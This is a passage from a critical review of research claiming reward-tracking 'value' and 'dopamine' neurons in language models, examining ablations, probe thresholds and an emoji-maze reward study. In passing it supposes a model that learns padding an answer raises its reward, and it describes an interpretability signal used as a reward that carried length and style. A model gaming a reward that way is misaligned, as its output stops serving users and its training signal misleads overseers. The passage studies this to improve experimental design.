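Xu and colleagues also tested whether the value neurons are specific to reward. Removing them from layer 2 reduced accuracy by 38.2 percentage points on MATH500, 40.2 on easier maths problems and 16.0 on science questions. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 on another.

Recall questions also have correct and incorrect answers, so a model could estimate its chance of success on them as it could in maths. If the value neurons encode expected success in general, it is not obvious why removing them should leave recall performance intact. The result fits better with the neurons contributing to reasoning than with their predicting reward.

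The difference could also be due to length, since maths solutions are long and factual answers usually take only a few words. If the damage caused a fatal mistake on 0.5% of tokens, a 200-token solution would avoid one 37% of the time and a 5-token answer 98% of the time, even if the neurons had no special connection to reasoning or reward.

Kong and colleagues used a stronger design to study grammar in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*. They suppressed part of the activity of a few neurons and compared the result with a control that damaged the model's general text prediction equally. The suppression mainly harmed grammar, while the control did more harm on other benchmarks, so general damage can't explain the pattern. An equivalent test for value neurons would need a control that harms maths as much as suppressing those neurons does, and a separate measure of how well the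 model judges its chances of success.

As further evidence, Xu and colleagues report that removing value neurons in early layers disrupts a later neuron that tracks prediction errors. They removed 20% of the neurons, although removing 1% was enough to ruin the model's maths. Removing a random 20% caused much less disruption, but removing so many value neurons could disrupt many later neurons, including ones unrelated to reward.

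The paper's abstract claims "causal evidence" that value neurons encode reward information. But its section on the experiments calls the results preliminary, because of the overlap with large activations and because probes trained on different responses might select different neurons.

### Dopamine neurons

Xu and colleagues call coordinates that predict changes in the chance of success "dopamine neurons". They split each response into paragraphs and ran many continuations from the end of each paragraph to estimate its Monte Carlo value. The prediction error for a paragraph is its value minus the previous value, with almost no discounting. They then trained a probe with 32 hidden units to predict this error from the paragraph's average activations.

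The researchers selected neurons in the same way as before, and again the pruned probe did about as well as the full one. They illustrate the result with neuron 1,517 in layer 5. In their examples, the neuron's activation peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when the model makes a mistake. The neuron was also among the top 50 in its layer on a second set of maths problems.

The rank correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged 0.281 across all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model when the researchers trained and tested only on paragraphs where the value changed by more than 0.3. With a threshold of 0.1, the average was 0.152.

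A true error signal should stay near zero when a paragraph goes as expected. The threshold removes these paragraphs from the test, though they would best distinguish an error signal from other signals.

Looking only at changes of more than 0.3 also makes it easier for a plain value signal to pass. Values here lie between 0 and 1, so after such a change, a value above 0.7 must have risen and a value below 0.3 must have fallen. For example, if the value goes from 0.1 to 0.8, from 0.4 to 0.9, from 0.9 to 0.2 and from 0.6 to 0.1 in four paragraphs, the new value alone has a correlation of 0.95 with the change.

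The prior value is informative for the same reason. If it is above 0.7, only a fall can pass the threshold, and if it is below 0.3, only a rise can. A signal that the problem is hard could therefore predict positive errors. The researchers reduced this effect by subtracting each neuron's average over the response, which removes any constant signal. But that average includes later paragraphs, so subtracting it also adds information about the rest of the response to the measurement.

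One could apply the two-sided test by first grouping paragraphs by the Monte Carlo value before each paragraph and checking whether the signal rises with the value after it within each group. One could then group them by the value after and check whether the signal falls as the value before rises. Paragraphs that change the value only slightly would have to stay in the data.

Xu and colleagues also used the probe to guide a model's reasoning. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four possible continuations and kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for asking the model how likely each continuation was to be right. A probe trained on MATH500 also helped on a different set of maths problems.

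This is good evidence that the probe's output is useful, but it tests only the new-value part of the prediction error. All four continuations start from the same point, so they share the same prior value. Ranking them by prediction error therefore gives the same order as ranking them by new value, so a plain value signal would do equally well.

The same experiment tests in practice whether the policy's probabilities reveal value. One method scored each continuation by how much more probable it was under the trained model than under the original. At the optimum of training with a drift penalty, this score would equal a scaled advantage. The method averaged 63.5%, below random choice.

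### Predicting correctness and expecting reward

A signal that predicts correct answers may represent correctness rather than expected reward. A student, for example, can tell that a proof is going badly without thinking about the grade. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, reward and correctness always coincided, so a signal for either would have given the same results.

One of their results suggests that the signal is at least partly present before reward training. They trained value probes on the original Qwen-2.5-7B and on two versions that other researchers had trained further with rewards for correct answers. About 44% of the original model's value neurons were also value neurons in each trained version, compared with 1% expected by chance. The overlap might also reflect coordinates with large activations, which the trained versions could have inherited from the original.

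Rewarding something arbitrary is one way to separate reward from correctness. *How's it going?*, a summary of research at New York University with David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov, describes language models trained on a maze of emoji. One emoji earned a positive reward, one a negative reward and one nothing, and the researchers chose emoji with similar emotional associations. They compared the model's activations before it moved to the rewarded emoji with those before it moved to the punished one to find a direction running from bad to good.

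In the trained models, this direction tracked the maze's goals. It also tracked whether answers to maths and general-knowledge questions were correct, even among answers given with similar confidence. Pushing the activations along this direction changed the model's expressed sentiment, its confidence, how often it backtracked and how often it refused requests. The effects were similar in models that had not been trained on the maze, and the results held when the rewarded and punished emoji were swapped.

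These experiments go further than a probe, because they include interventions and a reward that has no natural link to correctness. They suggest that reward training uses a general sense of good and bad that the model already has, which is broader than an estimate of return. The author says it is unknown whether the direction tracks the total reward of a path, as a value estimate should, and the direction may also reflect the model's tendency to approach one emoji and avoid the other.

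Broad signals can cause problems when used as rewards. *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL* rewarded a model during GRPO using a direction that had a 0.508 correlation with correctness. The model ended up less accurate than one trained only on final answers, which the post attributes to the direction also carrying information about difficulty, length and style. The result is tentative because each method was run only once, with 100 test questions.

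A cleaner comparison would use a reward that conflicts with correctness, such as the length bonus in the earlier example. If a model has learned that padding an answer raises its reward, an internal estimate of reward should rise when the analyst adds padding to an otherwise identical answer, while an estimate of correctness should not. If the signal rises, the analyst can adjust it within its normal range and check whether the model adds or cuts padding. A change in padding would show that the policy uses the signal.

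Independent replication would also help with the simpler questions. Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for a preregistered replication of their work and say it improved their understanding of the results, but they do not report its findings in their paper.
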